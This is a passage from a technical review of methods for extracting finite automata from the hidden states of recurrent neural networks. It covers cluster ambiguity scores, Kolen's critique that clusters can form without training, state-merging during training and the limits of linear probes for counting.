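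One of the tasks was Tomita 3, from a standard set of seven small regular languages. Its strings contain no odd run of b's after an odd run of a's. In the trained network, only four units were active, and their values formed 8 clusters out of 16 possible on-off patterns. In base-4 addition, the network reads two numbers digit by digit and outputs the digits of their sum. Six units were active, and their values formed 14 clusters. An automaton whose output depends only on its state needs just eight states for this task, one for each combination of the four digits with a carry of 0 or 1.

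All points in a cluster moved to the same cluster on any given symbol, so the transition table had no conflicts. For Tomita 3, minimisation reduced the 8 clusters to the 5 states of the smallest automaton. For example, it merged three clusters that no continuation can distinguish. All three accept, lead to the same fourth cluster on a, and lead only to one another on b or the symbol that separates strings.

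Oliva and Lago-Fernández then tested whether the clusters were stable. The networks had been trained on strings of at most 100 symbols but made no errors on strings of a million, whereas an ordinary LSTM began to fail on Tomita 3 after about 300,000 symbols. When the researchers displaced a hidden state from its cluster, the network returned to the expected sequence of clusters within a few steps. These networks correct small errors in the same way as the saturated chain. However, every task could be solved with a fixed number of states, and the researchers had added noise to produce saturation. The experiment shows that training can produce a nearly exact automaton, but not how often ordinary training does so.

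### Scoring clusters against a known automaton

To test clustering itself, Muškardin and colleagues use the labels described earlier, which give the known automaton's state for each hidden state. Ideally, all points in a cluster have the same label. The ambiguity of a cluster k measures how far it is from this ideal:

amb(k) = −Σ_q p_q log_{|Q|} p_q

Here p_q is the share of the cluster's points with label q, and |Q| is the number of automaton states. This is the entropy of the labels, and the base of the logarithm scales it to range from 0, when all the points have the same label, to 1, when all labels are equally common.

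Suppose a cluster has eight points with one label and two with another, and the automaton has four states. The shares are 0.8 and 0.2, and their logarithms to base 4 are about −0.161 and −1.161. The ambiguity is then 0.8 × 0.161 + 0.2 × 1.161, or about 0.36.

A clustering's score is either the plain average over its clusters or an average weighted by cluster size. For the faulty split of the parity network, the cluster containing A and B is one third even and two thirds odd, so its ambiguity is 0.92. The cluster containing only C scores 0. The plain average is 0.46, but the weighted average is 0.69 because the mixed cluster holds three quarters of the points. In the study, DBSCAN with ε = 0.5 had mean plain and weighted ambiguities of 0.002 and 0.179. Most of its clusters were evidently small and pure, while a few large ones were mixed.

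If the ambiguity is zero and the sample covers every transition, the clusters yield a correct automaton, though it may have more states than necessary. All the points in a cluster then have the same label q, so a given symbol moves them all to points with the label that follows q. Those points may be in different clusters, but any of these clusters can serve as the next state because they all represent the same automaton state.

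A low ambiguity score can also be meaningless, because the score is exactly zero when every point is its own cluster. The number of clusters therefore has to be reported with the score. Muškardin and colleagues considered a common alternative, normalised mutual information, but rejected it because it can penalise a pure clustering for having a few more clusters than necessary.

### Results from 1,950 networks

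Muškardin and colleagues analysed 1,950 trained networks, covering 59 regular languages, which finite automata can recognize, and 15 context-free ones, which need an unlimited memory such as a counter or a stack. The regular languages included three of the Tomita languages, the language of a messaging server model and those of 54 randomly generated automata, with at most 12 states each. The networks were plain tanh and ReLU networks, LSTMs and GRUs, trained on 50,000 words of 1 to 15 symbols. Running each network on a further 2,000 words gave about 10,000 different hidden states to cluster. Of the 1,416 networks for regular languages, the researchers kept the 1,350 that were at least 80% accurate.

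The table shows how often each method achieved zero ambiguity. Logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis are classifiers that use the correct labels to fit flat boundaries between classes, while the clustering methods use only the hidden states. Here n is the number of states in the smallest automaton, and α is the bandwidth the software estimates by default. For the context-free languages, the labels here exclude the contents of the stack.

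| Method | Mean number of clusters, regular languages | Perfect on regular languages (of 1,350) | Perfect on context-free languages (of 600) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | (uses labels) | 1,235 | 43 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | (uses labels) | 1,003 | 18 |
| k-means, k = n | 8.5 | 49 | 0 |
| k-means, k = 4n | 33 | 432 | 5 |
| k-means, k = 8n | 67 | 783 | 10 |
| DBSCAN, ε = 0.5 | 200 | 368 | 7 |
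| DBSCAN, ε = 1.5 | 99 | 639 | 12 |
| OPTICS | 156 | 16 | 0 |
| Mean shift, bandwidth α/8 | 391 | 1,331 | 260 |

On regular languages, logistic regression separated the automaton states perfectly in 91% of the networks. The states still may not form clusters, because flat boundaries can also divide an evenly filled region.

K-means rarely succeeded with one cluster per automaton state, but with eight clusters per state it was perfect in 58% of the networks. That still reduces about 10,000 hidden states to an average of 67 clusters. Needing extra clusters suggests that the networks, like the parity example, represent one automaton state in several places. Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023) point to a possible reason in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*. When they encoded an automaton by hand in saturated tanh units, the network had a cluster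 for each combination of state and symbol.

Minimisation can remove such duplicates if the transition table is right. Muškardin and colleagues extracted an automaton for Tomita 5, which requires even numbers of both a's and b's. It had more states than necessary but was equivalent to the correct one. On noisier tasks, many of the extra states can remain. Ginn and colleagues extracted transducers, which are automata that also write output, from networks trained to inflect words. Their transducer for Cebuano was as accurate as one written by linguistics students (86.5%), but it had 280 states instead of 30, even though the method includes minimisation. Minimisation keeps two states separate when they should be equivalent if even one of their recorded transitions is wrong or missing.

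Mean shift's scores, the best in the table, are mostly an artefact of how finely it divides the hidden states. It was also the only method for which a statistical test supported the claim that the weighted ambiguity is below 0.05 in 95% of cases. Because it was slow, Muškardin and colleagues ran it on only a quarter of the hidden states, or about 2,500 per network. In the most extreme case, it divided these into 1,448 clusters, on average fewer than two points per cluster. The researchers acknowledge that such clusterings hardly group the states and are therefore almost bound to be accurate.

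Ambiguity was lowest on average in GRUs and highest in plain ReLU networks, perhaps because ReLU values have no upper limit, while tanh units can saturate. More accurate networks generally had less ambiguous clusters, with a correlation of −0.80 across the regular-language networks.

On context-free languages, this correlation disappeared (−0.01), and the clusterings were much worse. The reference machine for these languages is a pushdown automaton, which has a finite set of locations and an unbounded stack. In a counting language, the height of the stack is the count. The researchers could not use the complete stack as a label, because it would create so many labels that separating them would be artificially easy and the clusters would be useless as a summary. They instead tried labeling each state by its location alone, by its location and top stack symbol, and by its location and stack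 height. With 8n clusters, k-means was perfect in 10 of 600 networks for the location alone and in 16 for each of the other two labels. The mean weighted ambiguity was between 0.23 and 0.25, compared with 0.018 on regular languages.

All 600 networks were more than 80% accurate, so poor training does not explain the difference. But the 15 languages include bracket languages as well as variations of a^n b^n. When a language mixes several kinds of brackets, the network has to store their order, which a single count cannot record. The totals do not measure counting alone, although there are good reasons to expect a pure counter to fail in the same way.

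### Why an unlimited count resists clustering

Recognizing a^n b^n requires a separate state for every number of a's, so any fixed number of clusters must eventually group two different counts in one cluster. On strings of at most 15 symbols, each count can have its own cluster, but the number of clusters then grows with the length of the longest string in the sample, and the transition table does not cover higher counts.

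Evenly spaced states cause a further problem. Suppose an exact accumulator's states for counts 0 to 19 are equally spaced along a line, and all counts occur equally often. With k = 5, k-means divides the line into five blocks of four counts. If each count has its own label, every block has an ambiguity of log 4 / log 20, or 0.46. On the symbol a, counts 0, 1 and 2 lead to another count in the first block, and only count 3 leads to the next block. By majority vote, the extracted automaton therefore stays in its first state however many a's it reads, so it does not count at all, even though the network counts perfectly.

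DBSCAN has no good setting for these states either. If ε is slightly smaller than the step between counts, every count that occurs often enough is a separate cluster, and if it is slightly larger, neighbouring counts link up and the whole line becomes one cluster. For a network that halves a distance at each a, starting from 1, ε = 0.01 keeps counts 0 to 5 separate but merges all higher counts, because the gaps between them are smaller than ε.

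Coarser labels do not avoid the problem. To recognize the end of a string in a^n b^n, the network must distinguish a remaining count of 0 from a count of 1. In an accumulator, the states for 0 and 1 are no further apart than those for 7 and 8, so their spacing does not reveal the boundary, though a logistic regression with the right labels could still find it. Failure to cluster is therefore not evidence against counting, since an exact accumulator would fail the test and a network that stores a limited table of counts could pass it.

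### Merging states instead of clustering them

Merrill and Tsilivis avoid choosing a number of clusters in advance. They start with a prefix tree, which has a separate node for every prefix of every sampled string. Each node stores the network's hidden state and its decision to accept or reject that prefix. The algorithm merges two nodes if they meet both of these conditions:

- The network accepts at both nodes or rejects at both.
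- The cosine similarity of their hidden states is greater than 1 − κ, where κ is a small threshold.

The merged node has the transitions of both original nodes. This creates loops, so the automaton can process strings that were not in the sample. Finally, minimising the automaton removes redundant states.

The rule thus combines behaviour with distance. Its behavioural part is weak because it compares only the current decision to accept or reject. In a^n b^n, a network should reject after both a and aa, although the two states are not equivalent. The method depends entirely on the similarity condition to keep them apart.

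For saturated networks, Merrill and Tsilivis scale the hidden states to length 1 and assume that each is within a distance δ of its fully saturated version, in which all d entries have the same absolute value. Two states that meet the similarity condition are then guaranteed to have the same saturated version if √κ < √2(1/√d − δ). With the 100 units and κ = 0.01 of their experiments, the inequality holds for δ up to about 0.029. Neighbouring saturated states are 0.2 apart on this scale.

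The experiments used tanh networks trained on the seven Tomita languages. With a prefix tree built from 300 strings, the method found the correct automaton for the first six languages in all five repetitions. For Tomita 7, it did so in three of five, with a mean accuracy of 99.6%. K-means with 20 clusters was also perfect on the first six, but its accuracy fell to 57% on Tomita 7, where the extracted automaton shrank to a single state. On Tomita 2, which contains repetitions of ab, setting the threshold κ to 0.5 merged so many states that the automaton accepted only the empty string. A very strict threshold left many redundant states, which minimisation then removed.

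Extraction also became easier when training continued after the network had reached perfect accuracy. For Tomita 6, networks trained for 2 and for 20 epochs (passes through the training data) were equally accurate, but extracting the correct automaton took far fewer strings with the network trained for 20. In most of the languages, the number of states before minimisation tended to fall as training went on. Merrill and Tsilivis suggest that larger weights push the units closer to saturation, which draws equivalent states together.

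*Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) extended the method to networks that read real numbers instead of symbols. The automata have intervals on their transitions, and merging again depends on the network's decision and the cosine similarity. On the original Tomita languages, the extracted automata agreed with the networks on all test strings.

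Two of these languages involve counting, but only modulo a small number. Membership in Tomita 5 depends on whether two counts are even, and membership in Tomita 6 depends on the difference between the numbers of a's and b's modulo 3. For Tomita 6, Slimi and colleagues extracted an automaton with three states, the minimum needed. Recognizing balanced strings requires the exact difference, which no finite automaton can track.

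The similarity condition would also fail on the simplest counter. Cosine similarity compares only the directions of two vectors. In the one-unit ReLU counter, the states 1, 2 and 3 all point the same way, so their cosine similarity is 1. If the network must accept only at zero, it rejects in all three states, and the rule merges them at any threshold. Merrill and Tsilivis recommend their method mainly for plain tanh networks and GRUs, whose behaviour tends to be finite-state. For LSTMs, they suggest extracting a counter automaton instead.

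## Why clusters appear without learning, and how extracted automata can mislead

Hidden states can form distinct clusters even in a network that has learned nothing, and an automaton extracted from those clusters can look as convincing as one extracted from a trained network. Clusters in a trained network may therefore not be a result of training.

### Clusters in networks with random weights

Psychologists had used the Reber grammar, a small automaton that generates strings from seven letters, to study how people learn rules implicitly. In the late 1980s, Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland trained recurrent networks to predict the next letter of Reber strings, found clusters in the hidden states, and attributed them to training. Kolen (1994) disagreed in *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, pointing out that a diagram from the same group showed the states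 already grouped by the latest letter before training.

In his own demonstration, Kolen ran an untrained logistic network with two hidden units on every Reber string of up to eight letters. He drew its weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The hidden states clustered by the last two letters, which determine the automaton's state in the Reber grammar, so each cluster belonged to one state. Clusters like these would get a perfect score on the ambiguity measure of Muškardin and colleagues. Kolen found a similar hierarchy of clusters in a second-order network with a separate random matrix for each letter.

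The clusters appear because the state update is a contraction: when two states receive the same symbol, it brings them closer together. A single linear unit is enough to show the effect:

h' = 0.4h + 0.6 on a, and h' = 0.4h on b

If the state starts between 0 and 1, it lies in [0.6, 1] after an a and in [0, 0.4] after a b, whatever came before. Each cluster splits in two according to the second-to-last symbol. States after bb lie in [0, 0.16], after ab in [0.24, 0.4], after ba in [0.6, 0.76], and after aa in [0.84, 1].

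These clusters are a poor guide to the number of a's in a string. When the hidden state starts at 0, ab and ba end at 0.24 and 0.6, in different clusters, even though each contains one a. The string aaaaabab has six a's and bbbbabab has two, yet they end close together, at 0.303 and 0.278.

Extracting an automaton would not reveal the problem. With the four clusters above, all the states in a cluster move to the same cluster on a given symbol, so the transition table has no conflicts. From the ba cluster, for example, an a leads to aa and a b leads to ab. If the output depends only on the cluster, the automaton agrees with the network on every string and correctly describes it as keeping track of the last two symbols.

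Kolen suggested that training fits the readout to clusters that exist even without learning. This could work for the Reber grammar, where the readout needs only the last two letters. It could not work for parity, because half of all long random strings of zeros and ones with the same last two symbols contain an even number of ones, so any labeling of these clusters would do no better than chance. How much Kolen's result should worry us therefore depends on how well the recent symbols predict the answer.

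### The bias towards recent symbols

Kolen's weights were not especially small, but the logistic function has a slope of at most 1/4. A plain logistic network is therefore a contraction whenever its recurrent matrix stretches every vector by a factor of less than 4, and more than 99% of random two-by-two matrices of his kind meet this condition. The slope of tanh can reach 1, so a tanh network needs smaller weights for the same guarantee. Hammer and Tiňo (2003), in *Recurrent Neural Networks with Small Weights Implement Definite Memory Machines*, proved more generally that small weights and a squashing function make the state update a contraction. A definite memory machine has an output that depends only on a fixed number of the latest symbols. Since researchers usually start training from small weights, most networks begin close to such a machine.

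Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková (2004), in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, give a bound on how close the states must be. Suppose every symbol shrinks distances by at least a factor C, which is less than 1, and the network has N logistic units. Two states can be at most √N apart, because each unit lies between 0 and 1. Each symbol that two strings share at the end multiplies the distance by at most C, so after r shared symbols

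distance ≤ C^r √N

With 16 units and C = 0.5, the network's states after reading any two strings that share their last ten symbols are less than 0.004 apart. If the readout is smooth, the outputs must be close too. In *Markovian bias of neural-based architectures with feedback connections*, Tiňo, Hammer and Bodén use this to show that a machine with a long enough finite memory can match a contracting network's outputs to any desired accuracy.

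Such networks also produce clusters within clusters. In the one-unit example, the states split into clusters by the last symbol, then into smaller ones by the last two symbols, then the last three, and so on, giving a nested structure like that of the Cantor set. *Architectural Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2003) proves that the states of networks with small initial weights form fractal clusters, and bounds their dimension using the entropy of the input source. Hierarchical clustering of an untrained network's states will therefore produce a deep, orderly tree that is easy to mistake for learned structure.

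The clusters are still useful because recent symbols often predict the next one well. Tiňo and colleagues turn untrained networks into predictive models by counting which symbols follow each cluster. These models resemble Markov models that use a longer memory for some contexts than for others. Tiňo and colleagues advise treating them as "null" models and crediting training only with what a trained network adds.

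An untrained contraction can even resemble a counter on strings such as a^n b^n. During the first four a's, the one-unit network passes through 0.6, 0.84, 0.936 and 0.974. Each count has its own state, and the gaps shrink by a constant factor, as in the trained networks that count by contraction. But the network lacks the expansion on b that would undo the contraction on a. A researcher who looked only at the a's could easily mistake this network for half of a learned counting mechanism.

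### Close states that later separate

A contraction keeps nearby states close whatever inputs follow. In Kolen's *Fool's Gold* (1993), the problem arises because the network instead drives nearby states apart. Kolen set up a network of three tanh units that outputs A when the first unit is negative and B otherwise, and started it from 1,000 states within a ball of radius 0.01. All 1,000 states gave the same output at the start, after one step and after ten steps. After 17 steps some gave A and others B, and after 50 steps they had spread over the whole region the network visits.

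States in the original ball that later gave different outputs were by definition not equivalent, but a clustering method would almost certainly have grouped them together. Smaller clusters do not solve the problem, because their states also separate, only later. Grouping nonequivalent states creates conflicts in the transition table, which make a deterministic network look like a nondeterministic machine.

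A simpler example of Kolen's is the doubling map, h' = 2h mod 1. Suppose the output is A when h is below 0.5 and B when it is above, and compare the starting states 0.300 and 0.301. Their outputs agree through the sixth step, when the states are 0.2 and 0.264. The seventh step takes them to 0.4 and 0.528, which give the outputs A and B.

Like chaotic networks, the a^n b^n networks that shrink a distance on each a and stretch it on each b have this property, and they need it to work. With factors of 0.5 and 2, the gap between the states after 10 and 11 a's is about 0.0005. After ten b's it grows to 0.5, and the network should accept in one case and not in the other. A method that merges these two states because they are close loses the count.

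Kolen acknowledged that none of this matters to an engineer who trains a network only to obtain an automaton and then discards the network. But he drew a much stronger conclusion about understanding networks, which was that ideas such as an information-processing state make sense only for systems with discrete time and discrete states, not for continuous ones.

Casey proved, according to the 1996 revision of Blair and Pollack's *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers* (1995), that if a network robustly implements a finite automaton, dividing its state space finely enough will recover that automaton. A continuous network can therefore have well-defined discrete states, but it is hard to tell whether a particular network does.

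Blair and Pollack's test groups states by their future outputs rather than by distance. It applies Hopcroft's splitting procedure to the network's state space, starting with the states where the network accepts and those where it rejects. If the splitting stops, the resulting automaton describes the network exactly. A computer has to round the states to a grid, so they run the procedure on a coarse grid and a fine one. An automaton of the same size on both suggests finite-state behaviour, while one that keeps growing suggests that no finite automaton fits.

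They applied the test to second-order networks with two hidden units, trained on Tomita's original small sets of strings. For Tomita 6, which requires a count modulo 3, correct answers on the training strings were little evidence of what the network had learned. It classified every training string correctly after 200 epochs, but the largest automaton had 7,123 states on the coarse grid and 39,200 on the fine one. By epoch 600 it had three states on both, the minimum for the language. In the Tomita 4 network, the change to finite-state behaviour happened between epochs 371 and 372, when the weights moved a total distance of only 0.004.

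The hidden states of the network for Tomita 5, where both counts must be even, looked like scattered points with no obvious clusters. The procedure gave an automaton with 21 states on the coarse grid but only seven on the fine one; the minimum is four. Blair and Pollack took this as a sign of finite-state behaviour that only a fine grid can detect. They stress that their test gives empirical evidence, not proof, but the example suggests that a network can track remainders without forming visible clusters.

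### A rotating point that seems to count

Kolen's other argument concerns the researcher's choice of regions. Imagine a point moving around a circle at constant speed. At regular intervals, an observer writes r if the point is in the right half and l if it is in the left half. If the point moves 45 degrees between observations, the record repeats rrrrllll. At 60 degrees it repeats rrrlll, and at 30 degrees it repeats rrrrrrllllll.

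When the half circle is not a whole number of steps, the two runs can differ by one. At 50 degrees per step, from a suitable starting point, the record begins rrrrllll, rrrllll. Kolen collects the sequences from many points moving at different speeds. Together they form a language that no finite automaton can recognize, because the number of l's depends on the number of r's and neither has an upper limit. If the observer instead divides the circle into three regions, the same motion produces records with three matched runs, and the language moves up another class in the standard hierarchy of formal languages.

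The example is a good warning against inferring a counter from matched runs in a record of cluster labels. It is weaker evidence that the computation exists only in the observer's interpretation. The unbounded language comes from pooling many points, while a single point moving 45 degrees per step visits only eight positions. The points also receive no input, whereas a network for a^n b^n must answer correctly for any n someone chooses.

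A small disturbance would distinguish this system from a counter. Suppose the 45-degree point has produced two r's and someone pushes it forward an extra 90 degrees, into the left half. It then produces four l's, because the length of that run depends only on the point's speed and where it enters the left half. A system that had counted two r's would produce two l's.

### Does training change the clusters?

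For regular languages, clusters are less ambiguous in networks that have learned their task better, as the correlation of −0.80 between accuracy and ambiguity indicates. This would not be expected if clusters came only from the architecture. Muškardin and colleagues also followed a plain network, an LSTM and a GRU through training. Ambiguity fell as accuracy rose, with rank correlations of −0.87, −0.96 and −0.90. When a network stayed accurate on sequences of 100 to 200 symbols, its clusters stayed as unambiguous as before.

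This is good evidence that training improves the match between clusters and automaton states, but it does not show how much of the match existed before training. The lack of such a correlation for context-free languages may be partly due to the samples. All 600 context-free networks were more than 80% accurate, while some of the regular-language networks were much less accurate, and a correlation is harder to detect when accuracy varies little. Even so, high accuracy clearly did not guarantee good clusters for the context-free languages.

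### How training merges equivalent histories

The streaming parity study of van Rossem and Saxe answers Kolen more directly, because it explains why training would bring equivalent states together. Their network had one recurrent layer of 100 ReLU units and a linear readout. They trained it from small initial weights for 1,000 epochs, using gradient descent on the squared error without momentum or regularisation. They counted two hidden states as merged if the distance between them was below 1% of the standard deviation of the states.

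Their theory starts from two strings that require the same output, one of which the network already gets right. Moving the second string's hidden state towards that of the first will usually improve its output, because the readout is continuous. Gradient descent can therefore reduce the error by merging the two states, even though the training objective doesn't require it.

To make this precise, they consider two nearby states and N continuations that follow both in the training data. They let gradient descent move the two states freely and adjust a separate linear map from state to output for each continuation. If d₀ is the initial distance between the states, the final distance d satisfies

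d² = A/2 + √(A²/4 + B²), with A = d₀² − κs and B² = κD

Here D is the mean squared difference between the target outputs of the two strings over the N continuations. The quantity s measures how strongly the outputs initially depend on the state, and κ is N times the ratio of the states' learning speed to that of the output maps. If the targets ever differ, B is positive and the states stay apart. If the targets always agree, B is zero, and the states merge when κs is greater than d₀². For example, if d₀ = 0.2, κ = 1 and s = 0.1, then A = −0.06, and the final distance is zero when D = 0 but about 0.98 when D = 1.

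In this account, the contraction in an untrained network helps states merge, because small initial weights bring the states of long strings close together and so make d₀ small. The theory therefore predicts that longer strings merge more readily than short ones, and that merging requires enough data and small enough initial weights. The experiments matched these predictions. Pairs began to merge only when both strings exceeded a certain length, which explains why the extracted automaton kept redundant states.

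Van Rossem and Saxe found that the mean distance between hidden states never decreased during training, so an overall contraction does not explain why some states merged. The merged pairs are even stronger evidence, because none had opposite parity, whereas many would have if states had merged only because their strings ended alike.

The model of two nearby states does not explain why the network first builds a tree with a separate state for every string. To explain this, van Rossem and Saxe use a second version in which the two states can move at different speeds. One state then moves ahead of the other, so the distance between them grows before it shrinks. They observed the same pattern in the network, more often when the two strings differed greatly in length.

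Once enough states have merged for every transition to lead to an existing state, the automaton is finite and its behaviour is fixed for strings of any length. The error on long strings dropped abruptly at all tested lengths at once, and across runs with different training settings, accuracy jumped from chance to 100%. Strictly, Kolen's first objection still applies, since states that are very close but not identical could separate later. But the error also went to zero on sequences of up to 10,000 symbols, a thousand times the length of the longest training string.

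The researchers found similar results with tanh units and with random automata of up to seven states. All of these tasks, like parity, have finite-state solutions. For an unlimited count, the theory's condition allows equivalent states to merge, such as those after aba and aab, but not states with different counts if the training data contain a continuation that distinguishes them. Merging could therefore remove the order of the symbols from the state, but it could not produce a finite automaton that counts without limit. Another mechanism would be needed to explain how a network extends its count to new values.

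### Controls for recency

The most direct control is to repeat the whole analysis on untrained networks with the same architecture. Suppose a researcher runs the one-unit contraction on all 32 strings of five symbols and labels each final state with the number of a's in its string. The ambiguity is 0.85 with one cluster, 0.70 with four (one for each pair of final symbols), 0.39 with sixteen, and zero with one cluster per string. It falls as clusters are added even though the network has learned nothing, so a trained network's score is meaningful only when compared with an untrained network's score for the same number of clusters.

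Several random initializations are better than one, and they should include the weight scale used in training, since that scale determines how strongly the network contracts. Training only the readout on top of the random network also helps. In the LSTM experiments of Dave and colleagues, this was enough to match the average accuracy of fully trained networks on near misses.

Another control is to compare strings that separate the count from the recent symbols. For example, aaaaabab and bbbbabab have the same length and the same last four symbols but different counts, while aabb and bbaa have the same length and count but different endings. In the one-unit contraction, the final states are 0.025 apart for the first pair and 0.71 apart for the second, the opposite of what we would expect if distance reflected the count. When testing a trained network, the shared ending should be long enough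 that an untrained version reaches nearly the same state for both strings.

Distances between the states after matched strings can still mislead, because a network may keep both the count and the latest symbol in its state. The states after aab and aba would then be in different clusters even if they were equivalent for the task. The researcher can test whether two states are equivalent by starting the network from each, feeding it the same continuations, and comparing the outputs. Testing states in the same cluster shows whether the cluster mixes states that behave differently, and testing states from different clusters shows which clusters an automaton could merge.

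The continuations have to be long enough to reveal a difference in the count. In a^n b^n, the correct outputs after 10 and 11 a's are the same for every continuation of fewer than ten symbols, and the shortest continuation that distinguishes the two states is ten b's. With two symbols there are only 2,047 continuations of up to ten symbols, including the empty one, so for a small network the researcher can try them all.

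## Linear separability and probes for the count

The states of an exact accumulator form no clusters, but a classifier trained on the correct labels can still separate them by count. Researchers therefore often train a linear probe to test whether the counts are linearly separable in the hidden state. "Linearly separable" has at least three meanings here, and a network's counts can be separable in one sense but not another. In some settings, a positive result is also guaranteed in advance.

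### Three meanings of "linearly separable"

In one sense, counts are linearly separable if, for each count, a flat boundary separates it from all the others. An exact accumulator whose state is h = n after n a's fails this test because its counts lie along a line, where a flat boundary is a threshold. A threshold can separate the lowest or highest count from the rest, but it can't separate 1 from both 0 and 2.

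A weaker meaning requires one linear score per count, with the highest score always belonging to the right count. On the same line, these scores work for every n:

s_k(n) = kn − k²/2

At n = 2, for example, the scores for k = 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 0, 1.5, 2 and 1.5. The k closest to n has the highest score because s_k(n) equals n²/2 − (n − k)²/2, and the first term is the same for all k.

In the last meaning, a linear regression predicts the count as a weighted sum of the state's entries plus a constant. If every prediction is less than half a unit off, rounding gives the right count, and so does choosing the highest of the scores above with the prediction in place of n. Choosing the highest score also works if each count can be isolated. The ideal networks from earlier show that it can work even when no linear regression is this accurate, or when some counts cannot be isolated.

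| Ideal network | One boundary isolates each count | Highest score gives the count | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact accumulator, counts 0 to 5 | Only 0 and 5 | Yes | Exact |
| Distance halved at each a, counts 0 to 5 | Only 0 and 5 | Yes | R² = 0.82, but only two of six counts right after rounding |
| Three-unit saturated chain, counts 0 to 3 | Yes | Yes | Exact |
| Rotation by 90 degrees, remainders 0 to 3 | Yes | Yes | R² = 0.80, but remainders 0 and 1 get the same prediction |

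R² is the share of the variance in the true counts that the predictions explain. A high R² can mean little, as the halving network shows, so it is useful that *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) also reports the mean error in count units and the share of predictions that are correct after rounding. Errors can also grow with the count. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) found that a linear readout recovered the running count at every depth in six open-weight language models, but at the last layer it became less accurate as the count rose.

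Whether a linear boundary can isolate one count from all the others depends mostly on whether the path of states bends. Suppose a squashing function bends the accumulator's line slightly, so that the state after n a's is (n, n²/100). The quantity 100y − 2kn + k², where y is the second entry, is linear in the state and equals (n − k)². It is 0 at count k and at least 1 at every other count, so each count can now be isolated by its own linear boundary, even though the network counts no better than before.

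A linear probe that gives the correct count the highest score is even easier to find when each count has only one hidden state. If p_k is the state for count k, the scores p_k · h − |p_k|²/2 pick the p_k nearest to h, which gives the correct count wherever the states lie, as long as they are distinct. The probe's success is therefore informative only when strings with the same count reach different states. This is usual in trained networks, and it was the case in the 91% of regular-language networks in which Muškardin and colleagues could separate the automaton states.

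### When a linear readout guarantees the result

If a network with a linear readout and one output per count classifies every test string correctly, its final states are linearly separable by count in the highest-score sense, because the readout's weights already separate them. A researcher who trains a linear probe on these states and gets 100% accuracy has only measured the network's accuracy again. If the probe scores lower, the cause is how the researcher trained it, since the readout shows that weights with perfect accuracy exist.

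The argument often applies to earlier steps too, because the network's state after reading the first three symbols of abaab is also its final state for the string aba. If the network answers correctly on all 63 strings of length five or less, the readout separates all 63 states with one set of weights.

Linear separability is more informative when the network never has to output the count. In the matching task of Grant and colleagues, the network only has to output another response token or the end marker, so its readout doesn't need to distinguish 7 from 8. A network that accepts or rejects a^n b^n never outputs the number of a's either. Its states must differ for different counts, but they don't have to be linearly separable. A successful linear probe in such cases therefore provides some information about the format of the count.

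A linear readout can also rule a format out. An exact count along a line can't supply the answer to a parity task directly, because 1 is odd and lies between two even numbers. The two-unit ReLU network for parity gets around this by placing its three states, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1), off a common line. Whoever finds that its states are separable by parity has rediscovered the readout. (For deep networks in general, *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) likewise attributes the success of linear probes to constraints that the architecture imposes.)

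### How many labellings a flat boundary can produce

With few points and many dimensions, a flat boundary can reproduce almost any labelling, including a random one. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, states the exact number, which several mathematicians had derived before him. Take m points in d dimensions and label each one yes or no, which can be done in 2^m ways. Assume that the points are in general position, so that in a plane, for instance, no three lie on a line. The number of labellings that a flat boundary can produce is then

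C(m, d) = 2 [ (m−1 choose 0) + (m−1 choose 1) + … + (m−1 choose d) ]

Cover's formula is for boundaries through the origin, and its sum stops one term earlier than the one here. *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) gives the version used here, which allows boundaries anywhere, and notes that it is an upper limit when the points are not in general position.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that adds the points one at a time. Suppose a boundary produces some labelling of the first m points and can be moved, without changing that labelling, until it passes through the new point. A tiny shift then puts the new point on either side, so the old labelling yields two new ones. Otherwise it yields one. Boundaries that must pass through a fixed point have one dimension less to vary in, which gives

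C(m + 1, d) = C(m, d) + C(m, d − 1)

For four points in a plane, the formula gives 14 linearly separable labellings out of 16. If the points are the corners of a square, the two exceptions give opposite corners the same label and adjacent corners different labels.

There are 32 five-letter strings of a's and b's. If their final states are in general position, flat boundaries can produce only 994 of the 2^32 two-class labellings in two dimensions, or about one in 4.3 million. In 15 dimensions they can produce exactly half of the labellings, in 20 dimensions about 96%, and in 31 dimensions all of them.

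A plain network with 20 units has 20-dimensional states, as does an LSTM with ten units if the researcher uses both h and c. In either case, a perfect boundary between the strings with three or more a's and the rest is no evidence that the network represents the count, because a boundary would probably exist even if the labels were random. In a two-unit network, such a boundary would be very unlikely with random labels. Using all 63 strings of length five or less reduces the share of separable labellings in 20 dimensions from 96% to about 0.4%. For any dimension d, half of all labellings are separable when there are 2(d + 1) points, which is Cover's capacity of two patterns per adjustable weight.

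Linear regression has a similar limit. It can fit any set of target values exactly if there are at most d + 1 points in general position in d dimensions, so with 21 such states in 20 dimensions it can fit the counts, their squares or random numbers.

Cover also asked when a set of labelled points determines the label of a new one. The new point is ambiguous if some boundary that fits the old labels passes through it, so the formula with d − 1 in place of d counts the ambiguous cases. With 32 points in two dimensions, 64 of the 994 separable labellings (about 6%) leave a 33rd point ambiguous. In 20 dimensions, the share is 96%. A probe that fits its training states perfectly in 20 dimensions may therefore be close to useless on new ones, so it should be judged by its accuracy on held-out strings.

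Real hidden states are rarely in general position. *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) points out that if they all lie in a flat subspace, the formula applies with the dimension of the subspace. Thirty-two states along a straight line allow 64 labellings, however many units the network has. Curved structures fall between flat subspaces and general position. In *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) prove that sets that bend into more directions allow more labellings.

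Counting every hidden state as a separate point can also be misleading. Ten thousand hidden states that form 20 very tight clusters in 30 dimensions behave like 20 points, so a linear boundary normally exists for every labelling of the clusters. The formula should therefore use the number of distinct clusters and the number of dimensions the states actually span. Both are harder to determine than the number of strings and units, and for noisy states both depend on a threshold.

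### Clean groups without an exact count

A probe can be perfect on every short string even though the network only approximates the count. Consider a leaky accumulator with one unit that starts at 0:

h' = 0.9h + 1 on a, and h' = 0.9h on b

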